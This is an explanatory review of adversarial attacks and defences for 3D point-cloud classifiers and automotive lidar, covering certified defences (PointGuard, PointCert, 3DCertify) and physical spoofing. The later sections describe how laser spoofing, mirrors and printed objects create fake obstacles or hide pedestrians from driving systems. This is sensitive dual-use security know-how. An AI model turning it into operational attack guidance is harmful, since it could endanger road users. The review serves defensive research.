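Researchers have designed attacks specifically for DUP-Net, GvG-PointNet++ and PointDP, but Sun and colleagues tested IF-Defense only against stronger versions of ordinary attacks. PGD, computed on the classifier alone and limited to shifting each coordinate by at most 0.05, reduced the accuracy of DGCNN with IF-Defense to 61.0% or 52.9%, depending on the surface network. Sun and colleagues expect a truly adaptive attack to reduce accuracy further, because IF-Defense begins with SOR.

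The papers on the newer defences APC, 3D-ANC and KNN-Defense describe no attack computed through the complete defence. *APC* presents untargeted white-box attacks as the upper bound of attack strength, but they would be an upper bound only if the attacker had access to the defence as well as the classifier. Such an attack looks feasible against APC, because its correction network consists of ordinary layers and the mask from the 2020 attack could stand in for the SOR step before it. The same mask would work for the SOR step in 3D-ANC.

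Diffusion defences are harder to test. *PCLD* (2024) extends PointDP by also purifying the features inside the classifier, layer by layer. This adds more random steps for the attacker's gradient to pass through, so a high score could again come from hidden gradients.

Alonso and colleagues attacked networks trained with MAPR directly, but their results show the warning sign. They also used T-PGD, a transfer attack that averages gradients from several other models. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 under T-PGD and under white-box PGD with a per-coordinate limit.

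| Network | Ordinary training, white-box | Ordinary training, transfer | MAPR, white-box | MAPR, transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 11.4% | 2.4% | 32.8% | 23.1% |
| PointNet++ | 11.6% | 9.3% | 61.8% | 47.5% |
| DGCNN | 7.5% | 39.2% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| CurveNet | 63.9% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| PointMLP | 10.8% | 21.6% | 55.8% | 50.9% |

With MAPR, the transfer attack was more effective than the other attack on all five networks. With ordinary training, the other attack had been more effective on DGCNN and PointMLP. MAPR may have hidden part of the gradient, perhaps through its extra geometric features, but the attacks' different budgets could also contribute. MAPR still resisted both attacks better than ordinary training did on every network, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain its whole gain here.

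New attack papers often test their attacks against old defences without adapting the attacks to them. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports success rates against SOR and DUP-Net, and its attacks do slightly worse than a few competing attacks against DUP-Net. These results show which attacks happen to survive the cleaning, but an attacker who knows about DUP-Net has had a more effective method since 2020.

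### Adaptive attacks that add or remove points

Every attack in the 2020 paper shifts points, including those used to test the pooling methods. DeepSym accepts clouds of other sizes by stretching or compressing each sorted list to a fixed length, but the paper doesn't test it against added or removed points.

PointDP's adaptive tests include attacks that add or remove points, and removal did the most damage on PointNet. However, Sun and colleagues describe both adaptive methods in terms of moving coordinates and don't explain how they adapted the choice of points to remove. A removal attack designed to defeat the denoiser might do more damage.

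Statistical outlier removal (SOR) could even help an attacker who removes points, since it tends to widen the holes the attacker makes. An attacker who adds points could get past SOR by placing them in small groups.

Hiding gradients also gives little protection against point removal, because an attacker can delete a point, run the system and check the output. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search works this way on undefended networks. IF-Defense took 1.0 second per cloud in tests by Wu and colleagues and 3.2 seconds in *APC*, so trying each of 450 critical points once would take between 7.5 and 24 minutes. That is slow, but practical for an attacker who needs to fool the system on only a few objects.

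## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Testing a defence covers only the attacks used in the test. A certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one point cloud, that no change within a stated budget alters the predicted label. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so it also holds against adaptive attacks, including ones that nobody has designed yet.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change under any attack within a stated budget, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test clouds that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies for that budget. No attack within the budget can push accuracy on the test set below this figure. Testing with real attacks gives an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might lower accuracy further.

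### Voting on random subsamples

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, introduced the first certified defence against adding, shifting and removing points. It can use any point cloud classifier and works in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of k points from the cloud. The default is 10,000 subsamples of 16 points.
2. Classify each subsample separately.
3. Output the label with the most votes.

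The classifier has to be trained on subsamples too, because 16 points look very different from a full cloud. SRS also classifies a random part of the cloud, but only once, so there is no vote to analyse.

The defence works because most small subsamples miss a small number of altered points. If an attacker shifts r of n points, the share of subsamples that contain none of them is

A = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) ≈ (1 − r/n)^k

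where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n points. With 1,024 points and subsamples of 16, A is 85% for r = 10 and 19% for r = 100. If the attacker moves every point, A is zero.

The theorem compares this share with the lead L, the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. It assumes the worst about every subsample that the attacker can affect, and the condition differs for each kind of attack:

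- **Removing r points:** L > 1 − A. The subsamples that contained a removed point disappear, and in the worst case all of them had voted for the winner.
- **Shifting r points:** L > 2(1 − A). The same subsamples disappear, and an equal number of new ones take their place. In the worst case, all the new ones vote for the runner-up, so the lead shrinks twice.
- **Adding r points:** L > C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1. All the old subsamples still exist, but new ones join them and may all vote for the runner-up.

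These conditions set no limit on distance, so a shifted or added point can be anywhere in space. For an attacker who combines adding, shifting and removing points, the theorem defines the number of changes as the size of the larger of the original and altered clouds, minus the number of points they share. Removing ten points and adding ten others therefore counts as ten changes, the same as shifting ten points.

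The winning class's lead in the vote can't exceed 100%, which limits how many changed points PointGuard can certify against. For shifting, more than half of the subsamples must contain no shifted points, even if the vote is unanimous. With a cloud of 1,024 points and subsamples of k = 16 points, this allows at most 43 shifted points. Smaller subsamples raise the limit but give the classifier fewer points from which to recognise the object.

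Liu, Jia and Gong also prove that the bound is tight, so no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the classifier. In the worst case, altering one of the 16 points in a subsample always changes its label. Real classifiers may do better, so the vote can be more robust than the certificate shows.

### Certified accuracy of PointGuard

Liu, Jia and Gong tested PointGuard with PointNet on ModelNet40, using clouds of 2,048 points, twice the usual number. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, that the conditions above require for clouds of this size and k = 16.

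| Points changed | Removing | Adding | Shifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 21 | 26 | 42 |
| 50 | 33 | 47 | 66 |
| 100 | 55 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 150 | 71 | Impossible | Impossible |

Certified accuracy was 69.7% with 30 shifted points, while a real attack that shifted 30 points reduced the undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. For removal, certified accuracy was 73.4% with 50 points removed, 64.3% with 100 and 53.5% with 150.

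These four figures can also be used to estimate certified accuracy for other attacks, because a correctly labelled cloud counts as certified whenever its lead is large enough. Adding 50 points requires a lead of 47 percentage points, which is between the leads required for shifting 30 points and removing 100. If all the figures come from the same trained network, certified accuracy for 50 added points must lie between 64.3% and 69.7%.

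Point removal is the easiest of the three attacks to certify against, although it is the hardest for most other defences to handle. Each of PointGuard's subsamples still has 16 real points, and the attacker can't create new subsamples that vote for a wrong label, so PointGuard doesn't have to detect or fill the hole.

The PointGuard paper compares its certified accuracy under point removal with DUP-Net's accuracy against one attack, but the DUP-Net figures are for its upsampling network alone. The complete DUP-Net's accuracy against that attack was almost exactly what PointGuard guarantees against any removal of 50 or 100 points. Even this comparison favours PointGuard if DUP-Net's clouds had the usual 1,024 points, because 100 points would be twice as large a share of those clouds as of PointGuard's.

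A guarantee against point removal isn't always desirable, because removing some points, such as those that form a cup's handle, can change the correct label.

PointGuard's guarantee is also probabilistic. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 of 2,048 points, so the defence estimates the vote shares from its 10,000 subsamples and sets cautious limits on each share. With the default settings, the chance that these limits are wrong for a given cloud is at most 1 in 10,000. If the limits for the top two labels overlap, PointGuard gives no answer.

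### Small shifts of the whole cloud

A guarantee that holds only for a limited number of changed points gives no protection against an attacker who moves all of them slightly. Shifting every point by 0.001 changes every subsample, even though nobody would notice the shift. On PointNet, SCP moves 34 points on average, which is below PointGuard's ceiling of 43, but PGD moves nearly all the points.

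Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, has the opposite strength. It adds random noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. The vote can't change as long as the L₂ length of the attacker's whole shift is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

as *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the formula. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winner's vote share, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The method needs a fixed number of coordinates, so it can't certify a cloud against added or removed points.

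Liu, Jia and Gong report that randomised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 0% with 30 shifted points, but their comparison made this result inevitable. They allowed a shifted point to move anywhere in the cube around the object, a distance of up to 3.46. With their noise level of 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 1.5, so the method can't certify a cloud against a single such shift. The same radius would cover shifting all 2,048 points by 0.033 each. The comparison therefore shows that randomised smoothing is unsuitable for a few large shifts, but it doesn't measure the method's protection against many small ones.

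### PointCert

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes randomness from the defence. It assigns each point to one of 400 groups by writing out the point's coordinates as text and applying a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. A classifier labels each group that isn't empty, and a majority vote decides the cloud's label.

Each point belongs to exactly one group, so adding or removing a point affects only one vote. Shifting a point can affect two, because its new coordinates may put it in a different group. If M₁ is the number of votes for the winner and M₂ the number for the runner-up, the guaranteed number of changes is

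t = (M₁ − M₂)/(2τ), rounded down

where τ is 1 for adding or removing and 2 for shifting or any mixture. (The formula subtracts one more vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.) The 2 is there because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If 300 groups vote "chair" and 60 vote "sofa", the certificate covers 120 added or removed points, or 60 shifted ones.

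An attacker who knows the hash function can change the last decimals of a coordinate to choose which group a new point joins. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the formula already assumes that every change affects as many votes as possible. But an attacker who shifts all the points slightly can reassign them all, so PointCert's guarantee, like PointGuard's, doesn't cover this attack.

Zhang and colleagues used clouds of about 10,000 points, so each group had about 25 points. On ModelNet40, their defence had a certified accuracy of 79% for any mixture of 50 changes, compared with 0% for PointGuard under the same conditions.

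That zero also follows from the settings. Zhang and colleagues set PointGuard's subsample size, k, to 256 so that both methods would have similar accuracy on unattacked clouds. With subsamples of 256 from 10,000 points, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 26 shifted points. They report that a smaller k tolerates more changes but makes PointGuard much less accurate on unattacked clouds, and they attribute the loss to the estimation of vote shares. However, 10,000 votes are enough to estimate each share to within about 2 percentage points, and PointGuard's own paper found only a slight loss of accuracy with k = 16. The difference between the two results may have more to do with how each team trained the classifier.

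The number of points in the cloud matters for both methods. Fifty changes are 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud, while the 30 shifted points in PointGuard's test were 1.5% of the cloud. If PointCert kept 25 points in each group, a 1,024-point cloud would have about 41 groups, so a unanimous vote would certify at most 20 added or removed points, or 10 shifted ones.

Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks on the complete voting systems. PointCert withstood them better than PointGuard did, except when the attacker removed thousands of points. PointCert's groups then became very small, while PointGuard could still draw subsamples of the usual size.

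PointCert was most accurate when its classifier had been trained on groups of points. A customer who can't retrain the classifier can put a completion network in front of it, which turns each group of about 25 points into a fuller shape. This gave higher certified accuracy than using an ordinary classifier without the network.

### 3DCertify

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, a verifier that covers small shifts of every point. It calculates the range of scores that the network could produce for all the clouds an attacker is allowed to make, rather than using votes.

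Suppose a feature is 2x − y, x lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and y lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The feature must then lie between 0.07 and 0.13. A verifier calculates such limits for every layer in turn, and certifies the cloud if the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range. The limits can be wider than the values the network can really reach, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

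Max pooling makes the limits much less precise, because the verifier often can't determine which of many points will supply the maximum. Suppose one value lies between −1 and 0.25, and another, x₂, lies between 0 and 1. An earlier verifier would record only that the maximum is at most 1. 3DCertify also records that it is at most 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which is a tighter upper limit whenever x₂ is below 1. Computing such limits for a thousand points together would take far too long, so 3DCertify pools up to ten values at a time and then pools the results.

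The next table shows results for ModelNet40 when the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.01. The certified share is the percentage of correctly classified objects for which the proof succeeded, so it isn't the same as certified accuracy. "Provable training" trains the network on the worst scores within the calculated limits instead of on attacked examples.

| Pooling and training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified share, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified share, 256 points |
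| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum, ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Maximum, provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average, ordinary | 81.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Average, adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Average, provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

After adversarial training, average pooling was easier to certify than max pooling, probably because the verifier can represent an average exactly. After provable training, max pooling was easier to certify, and the network's limits were much tighter. With 2,048 points, max pooling and provable training gave 77.4% accuracy and a certified share of 94.9%. Multiplying the two gives a certified accuracy of roughly 73%, which is an estimate because the team ran the verifier on only 100 randomly chosen test objects.

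A limit of 0.01 per coordinate is small compared with most attack budgets, although it was enough for PGD to defeat DUP-Net. This guarantee does not cover larger budgets, such as the 0.18 per coordinate used to test transfer attacks.

3DCertify can also certify a cloud against rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering. A rotation may move points much farther than 0.01, but a single angle determines all the movements, so there are far fewer possible clouds to check. The verifier approximates each coordinate as a linear function of the angle, adds a bound on the error and divides large ranges of angles into steps of 2 degrees.

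For clouds of 64 points, the proof covered 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way around the vertical axis. PointNet had been trained on objects randomly rotated around this axis. The share fell to 58.7% for rotations of up to 5 degrees around all three axes. It also fell as clouds grew, from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024, for rotations of up to 3 degrees around the vertical axis without dividing the range.

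The guarantees apply to a PointNet without its two alignment networks, which the verifier can't handle efficiently. They also don't cover added or removed points. *TPC* (2022) later used randomised smoothing to give probabilistic guarantees against similar transformations of point clouds. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists two smoothing methods for point clouds besides PointGuard: 3DeformRS, which also certifies against changes of shape, and an approach that accounts for a classifier's built-in invariances.

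### Cost and averaging without a proof

*APC* estimates that defences based on randomised smoothing need 100 to 10,000 forward passes per cloud, as well as extra training of the classifier. PointGuard uses 10,000 passes by default, but each processes only 16 points. The total is 160,000 points, about as many as in 78 full clouds of 2,048 points. PointCert divides the points into 400 groups, processes each point only once, and takes less than 0.51 seconds for a cloud of 10,000 points.

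These defences also lower accuracy on unattacked clouds. With smaller subsamples or groups, PointGuard and PointCert can withstand more changes, but each subsample or group is harder to classify. In the 3DCertify tests with 64 points and max pooling, provable training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%.

CausalPC, a 2024 defence, also combines the outputs for several altered copies of a cloud. Averaging gives a certificate only if there is also a proof of how far an attacker can move the average. *APC* reports CausalPC's accuracy under particular attacks, which doesn't guarantee anything about other attacks.

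In those tests, PointNet averaged 74.8% accuracy over 11 attacks with CausalPC, compared with 80.6% with IF-Defense. With CausalPC, it reached about 84% against added points and simple shifts, but only 38.3% against HiT. When an attacker removed 200 points, CausalPC raised PointNet's accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. DGCNN with CausalPC reached 47.7% against HiT and 61.1% against removal, but DGCNN without a defence reached 58.1% against removal.

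## Attacks on real sensors

The attacks described so far change coordinates in a stored point cloud. An attacker who wants to mislead a self-driving car usually can't access that file, so they have to influence the scanner's measurements by sending light into the scanner or changing what it scans.

A driving system has to find cars and people in a scan of a whole street, so it uses a detector. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The system ignores boxes that score below a threshold. An attacker can try to create a box where there is no object, or to make the box around a real object disappear.

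### One distance per ray

A lidar sends out short laser pulses in fixed directions and measures how long each echo takes to return. The light covers the distance twice, so

distance = speed of light × time / 2

An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface about 15 metres away.

An attacker who edits a stored point cloud can choose all three coordinates of a point, but one who attacks a real lidar can change only the point's distance along a ray, because the pulse's direction fixes the ray. By default, the spinning lidars used on cars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, as Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) explain in *You Can't See Me*. A strong fake echo therefore replaces the real one. A fake point in front of a wall leaves a hole in the wall, just as shifting a point along its ray would in a stored cloud. The attacker can add a point without replacing a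 real one only where the pulse would have returned no echo, for example in open sky.

Attacks on real sensors are also constrained differently. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attack on a lidar doesn't have to be inconspicuous in the point cloud, because people don't look at the cloud. The limits are how many points the attacker can control and how wide an angle those points cover.

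### Fake cars made of laser echoes

An attacker can add points by sending the lidar laser pulses that look like echoes. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues did this indoors to one real lidar, the 16-beam VLP-16. They created about 100 fake points, about 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. Earlier researchers had managed at most ten.

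They did the rest on a computer, merging the fake points into street scans recorded with a different, 64-beam lidar and giving the result to the detector of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Replaying the fake points without optimising them never produced an obstacle, even when they tried 100 angles and 100 random shapes. They then used full access to the network to search for the best rotation, distance and height for the whole group of points. With 60 points, this white-box attack created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car about 75% of the time.

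Real points helped the attack succeed. Apollo converts the point cloud into a flat grid seen from above, which loses height information, so its detector can group real points on the road with the fake ones. In one case, it combined 20 fake points with real ones to form an obstacle of 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, a fake obstacle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. Another kept a waiting car from moving off at a green light. The simulator replays recorded data and assumes the car does exactly what the software plans, so these tests show the system's decisions but not what would happen on a road. Cao and colleagues didn't try to attack the lidar of a moving car.

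A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but 60 can pass for one. Sun and colleagues found a likely reason. Detectors learn to recognise cars that return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden behind others, but they don't learn that a nearby car with nothing in front of it can't return so few. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved them to an empty spot just ahead of the lidar. All three detectors they tested, Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, detected every one.

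An attacker can fool a detector without any knowledge of its network by imitating the points of a hidden or distant car. In tests on KITTI, a standard collection of street scans, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against all three detectors when it used more than 60 points. By comparison, 20 fake obstacles optimised for Apollo 5.0, one of the three, all failed against the other two.

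Sun and colleagues' tests were also mostly digital. They could control up to 200 points on a real VLP-16 lidar, but they used it to make only two of their fake cars, one of 140 points and one of 47. When they merged these two into KITTI scans, the attack succeeded 87.7% of the time on Apollo 5.0, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN.

Training on fake cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, and it made both detectors much worse at finding the real cars that were hardest to see. A sparse fake car and a sparse real one can consist of the same points, so a detector needs information about what lies in front of and behind them to distinguish them.

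### Making real points disappear

Lidars and driving software discard echoes from very close to the sensor, since these may come from the car's own roof or from rain. The attack in *You Can't See Me* exploits this filter by replacing the real echo with a strong fake one that appears to come from within the discarded range. The filter then deletes the fake echo, so no point remains.

Unlike attacks that remove points from a file, this attack removes every point in a wedge of the scan, so it doesn't need saliency scores or access to the neural network.

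The team demonstrated the removal on a real VLP-16. Indoors, the attack removed every point in a wedge of about 45 degrees. Outdoors, it worked at up to 10 metres, but less well at longer distances and in daylight. A pedestrian walking in front of a parked car disappeared completely from the cloud while inside the wedge. The team also drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time.

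The team tested most detectors with simulated removal, deleting wedges from KITTI scans containing 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that were easy to detect. On average, a 3-degree wedge was enough to hide a pedestrian from Apollo, and a 15-degree wedge was enough to hide a vehicle. The next table shows how often three systems that combine lidar with a camera still detected the pedestrians.

| Wedge removed | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
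| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 80% | 63% |
| 2 degrees | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 4 degrees | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 degrees | 4% | 3% | 0% |

The systems missed nearly all the pedestrians even though the camera images were unchanged. Autoware, for example, accepts an object only if the camera's detection and the lidar's overlap by at least half, so it discards the camera's detection when the lidar detects nothing.

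The collisions were simulated too, on the assumption that every point in the wedge disappears. A car travelling at up to 32 km/h could hit a pedestrian or a stopped car even if the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive. When an obstacle reappears at distance d, a car with speed v and braking deceleration a can stop in time only if

d > v²/(2a)

(The paper prints this inequality the other way round.) At 32 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 6.6 metres.

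A vehicle that fails to detect an object doesn't always crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists several conditions for a collision, including that the attack continues with little interruption and that the driving system relies mainly on lidar.

### Shaped objects and mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a lidar without firing a laser at it. *SoK* (2022), an earlier review with the same short title, points out that a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in a chosen place can all produce the same false points.

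Changing an object's surface makes the sensor's rays stop earlier or later, which shifts the object's points. The attacker can't shift each point separately, as they could in a file, because the points have to lie on one solid surface. The shape also has to work from many positions as the car approaches.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes LiDAR-Adv, an attack that optimises an object's shape over many possible positions and orientations. The team 3D-printed one such object and scanned it with a lidar on a moving car. The Apollo driving system missed the object in all 36 frames, but detected a plain box in 12 of 18. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 36 separate trials would be.

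*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), by Tu and colleagues, describes an object that hides a car from a lidar detector when placed on the car's roof. The method starts with a mesh, simulates the lidar's rays to find the points the object would return, and adds those points above a car in a scan. It then moves the corners of the mesh to lower the detector's confidence that the car is there. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, puts the attack's success rate at 80%. The optimisation takes place in simulation, but an attacker could 3D-print the resulting shape.

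Optimising the mesh shifts points, but the finished object mainly adds points above the car. The detector still misses the car even if the car's own points stay where they were, so an attacker can hide an object by adding points as well as by removing them. Furniture or sports equipment that people carry on their cars could have the same effect by accident.

Results with physical objects are hard to compare and reproduce because teams use different set-ups and hardware, according to Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They propose a common test procedure and report that attacks designed in simulation also worked on a physical lidar. A success rate measured with one lidar and detector may still not hold for another.

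*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors can add false obstacles to a lidar's point cloud or hide real ones. A mirror redirects the pulse, but the lidar calculates positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line. It therefore places the reflected object behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the length of the light's path to the object, and may record nothing at the mirror's position. The paper confirms this geometry in real-world experiments, shows that mirrors can disrupt Autoware's object detection, and tests other mirror arrangements in a driving simulator.

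### What newer lidars prevent

Most of the laser experiments used the VLP-16, a lidar with a predictable firing pattern. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidars from two generations and three types of detector trained on five datasets. They criticise earlier work for relying on one lidar and for assuming that attackers had abilities nobody had demonstrated.

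Two features of newer lidars make it much harder to add points. Timing randomisation varies the intervals between the lidar's pulses, so an attacker can't predict when a fake echo has to arrive to produce a point at a chosen distance. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar gives its pulses a pattern and checks the echoes for it. Sato says in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* that injecting a chosen pattern of points works only on first-generation lidars. The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* depends on timing too, so randomisation should also hinder it.

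Attackers can also remove objects without such control, by flooding the lidar with pulses. Sato and colleagues developed this attack and used it to hide five real cars from newer lidars. Timing randomisation doesn't stop it, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires each pulse. Pulse fingerprinting made it much less effective, but researchers have since designed a version that works against some lidars with this feature.

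*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains why such flooding is hard to repair. False echoes replace the real ones, so the affected points appear at nearly random distances. In a stored cloud, this would look like a large random shift of every affected point along its ray. Statistical outlier removal might delete some of the scattered points, but it couldn't restore the real points they replaced, such as those on a car. The paper therefore tries to recover the scene from the full waveform, the record of the light received over time, before the lidar reduces it to a single distance.

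### Checks based on physics

A lidar point also shows that nothing solid stood on the ray between the sensor and that point. A stored point cloud of a single object doesn't contain this information if the sensor's position is missing.

CARLO, the defence proposed by Sun and colleagues, uses it to test every car that the detector reports. It divides the car's box into small cells and calculates

f = number of cells known to be empty / number of all cells in the box

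A real car blocks the rays, so they don't reach most of the box and f is low. A fake car made of 60 points lets most rays through, so f is high. This check takes about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO first runs a faster one that counts how many of the points in the box's direction lie behind it. If 600 rays enter the box and 540 of them return from the road beyond, the box can't contain a solid car.

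CARLO reduced the average success rate of fake cars to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake, and the few real cars among them were at least 40 metres away. A second defence, SVF, gives the detector extra information from the lidar's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears right beside the object that hides it. SVF lowered the rate to 2.3% but requires retraining the detector.

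Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that tried to shrink the detected box so that it contained less empty space. The attack failed, but it could only move the fake points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box. They acknowledge that about 1,500 well-placed points could make a fake car indistinguishable from a real one. Two years later, *You Can't See Me* showed that an attacker could inject thousands of points into a VLP-16. The attack used them to remove objects, not to build a dense fake car, but CARLO's assumed limit of 200 points no longer held for that lidar.

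CARLO gives no protection against removal. In *You Can't See Me*, the attack always succeeded against CARLO once all of the object's points were gone. CARLO also made the attack slightly easier, reducing the wedge needed to hide a pedestrian from 3.3 to 2.7 degrees. When only a few real points remained, CARLO misclassified them as a fake object and rejected the detection.

A removal attack leaves an empty wedge in the scan. This is suspicious because in a complete street scan, some rays in almost every direction hit the ground, a building or another object. Cao and colleagues' simplest check raises an alarm when the scan has a gap of more than 1 degree. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 attacks recorded with the real lidar. Its false alarm rate on about 7,480 unattacked KITTI scans was 0.02%. However, it can't detect added points, and it would probably miss a flooding attack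 that fills the wedge with random points.

The team also tested checks based on shadows, the areas behind objects that the lidar can't see. An existing method looks for points that belong to no detected object but lie in front of a shadow. It caught none of the complete removals, because no such points were left. An improved version, which looks for shadows with no matching object, caught 91.2% but raised false alarms on 17.5% of unattacked scans.

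None of these checks is well suited to physical objects. A printed shape on a car roof blocks rays like any other solid object and leaves no empty wedge. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting don't help against such shapes or against mirrors, because the echoes come from the lidar's own pulses.

Comparing different sensors could reveal any of the three kinds of change, since a camera may detect a pedestrian that the lidar misses, or show an empty road where the lidar data shows a car. But this helps only if the system treats the disagreement as a warning. Autoware requires both sensors to agree, so an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling only one of them. Cao and colleagues add that such comparisons work only if most of the sensors are working correctly.

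Other sensors can also check the car's own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) added false points to mislead a vehicle that tracks its location by comparing successive lidar scans. The attack works even in cities and indoors, where many real features should help the vehicle find its position. The paper's defence compares the motion estimated from the lidar with measurements from inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation and don't depend on light. It detected the attacks and reduced the error in the vehicle's position, but it would probably miss a fake car that didn't change the position estimate.
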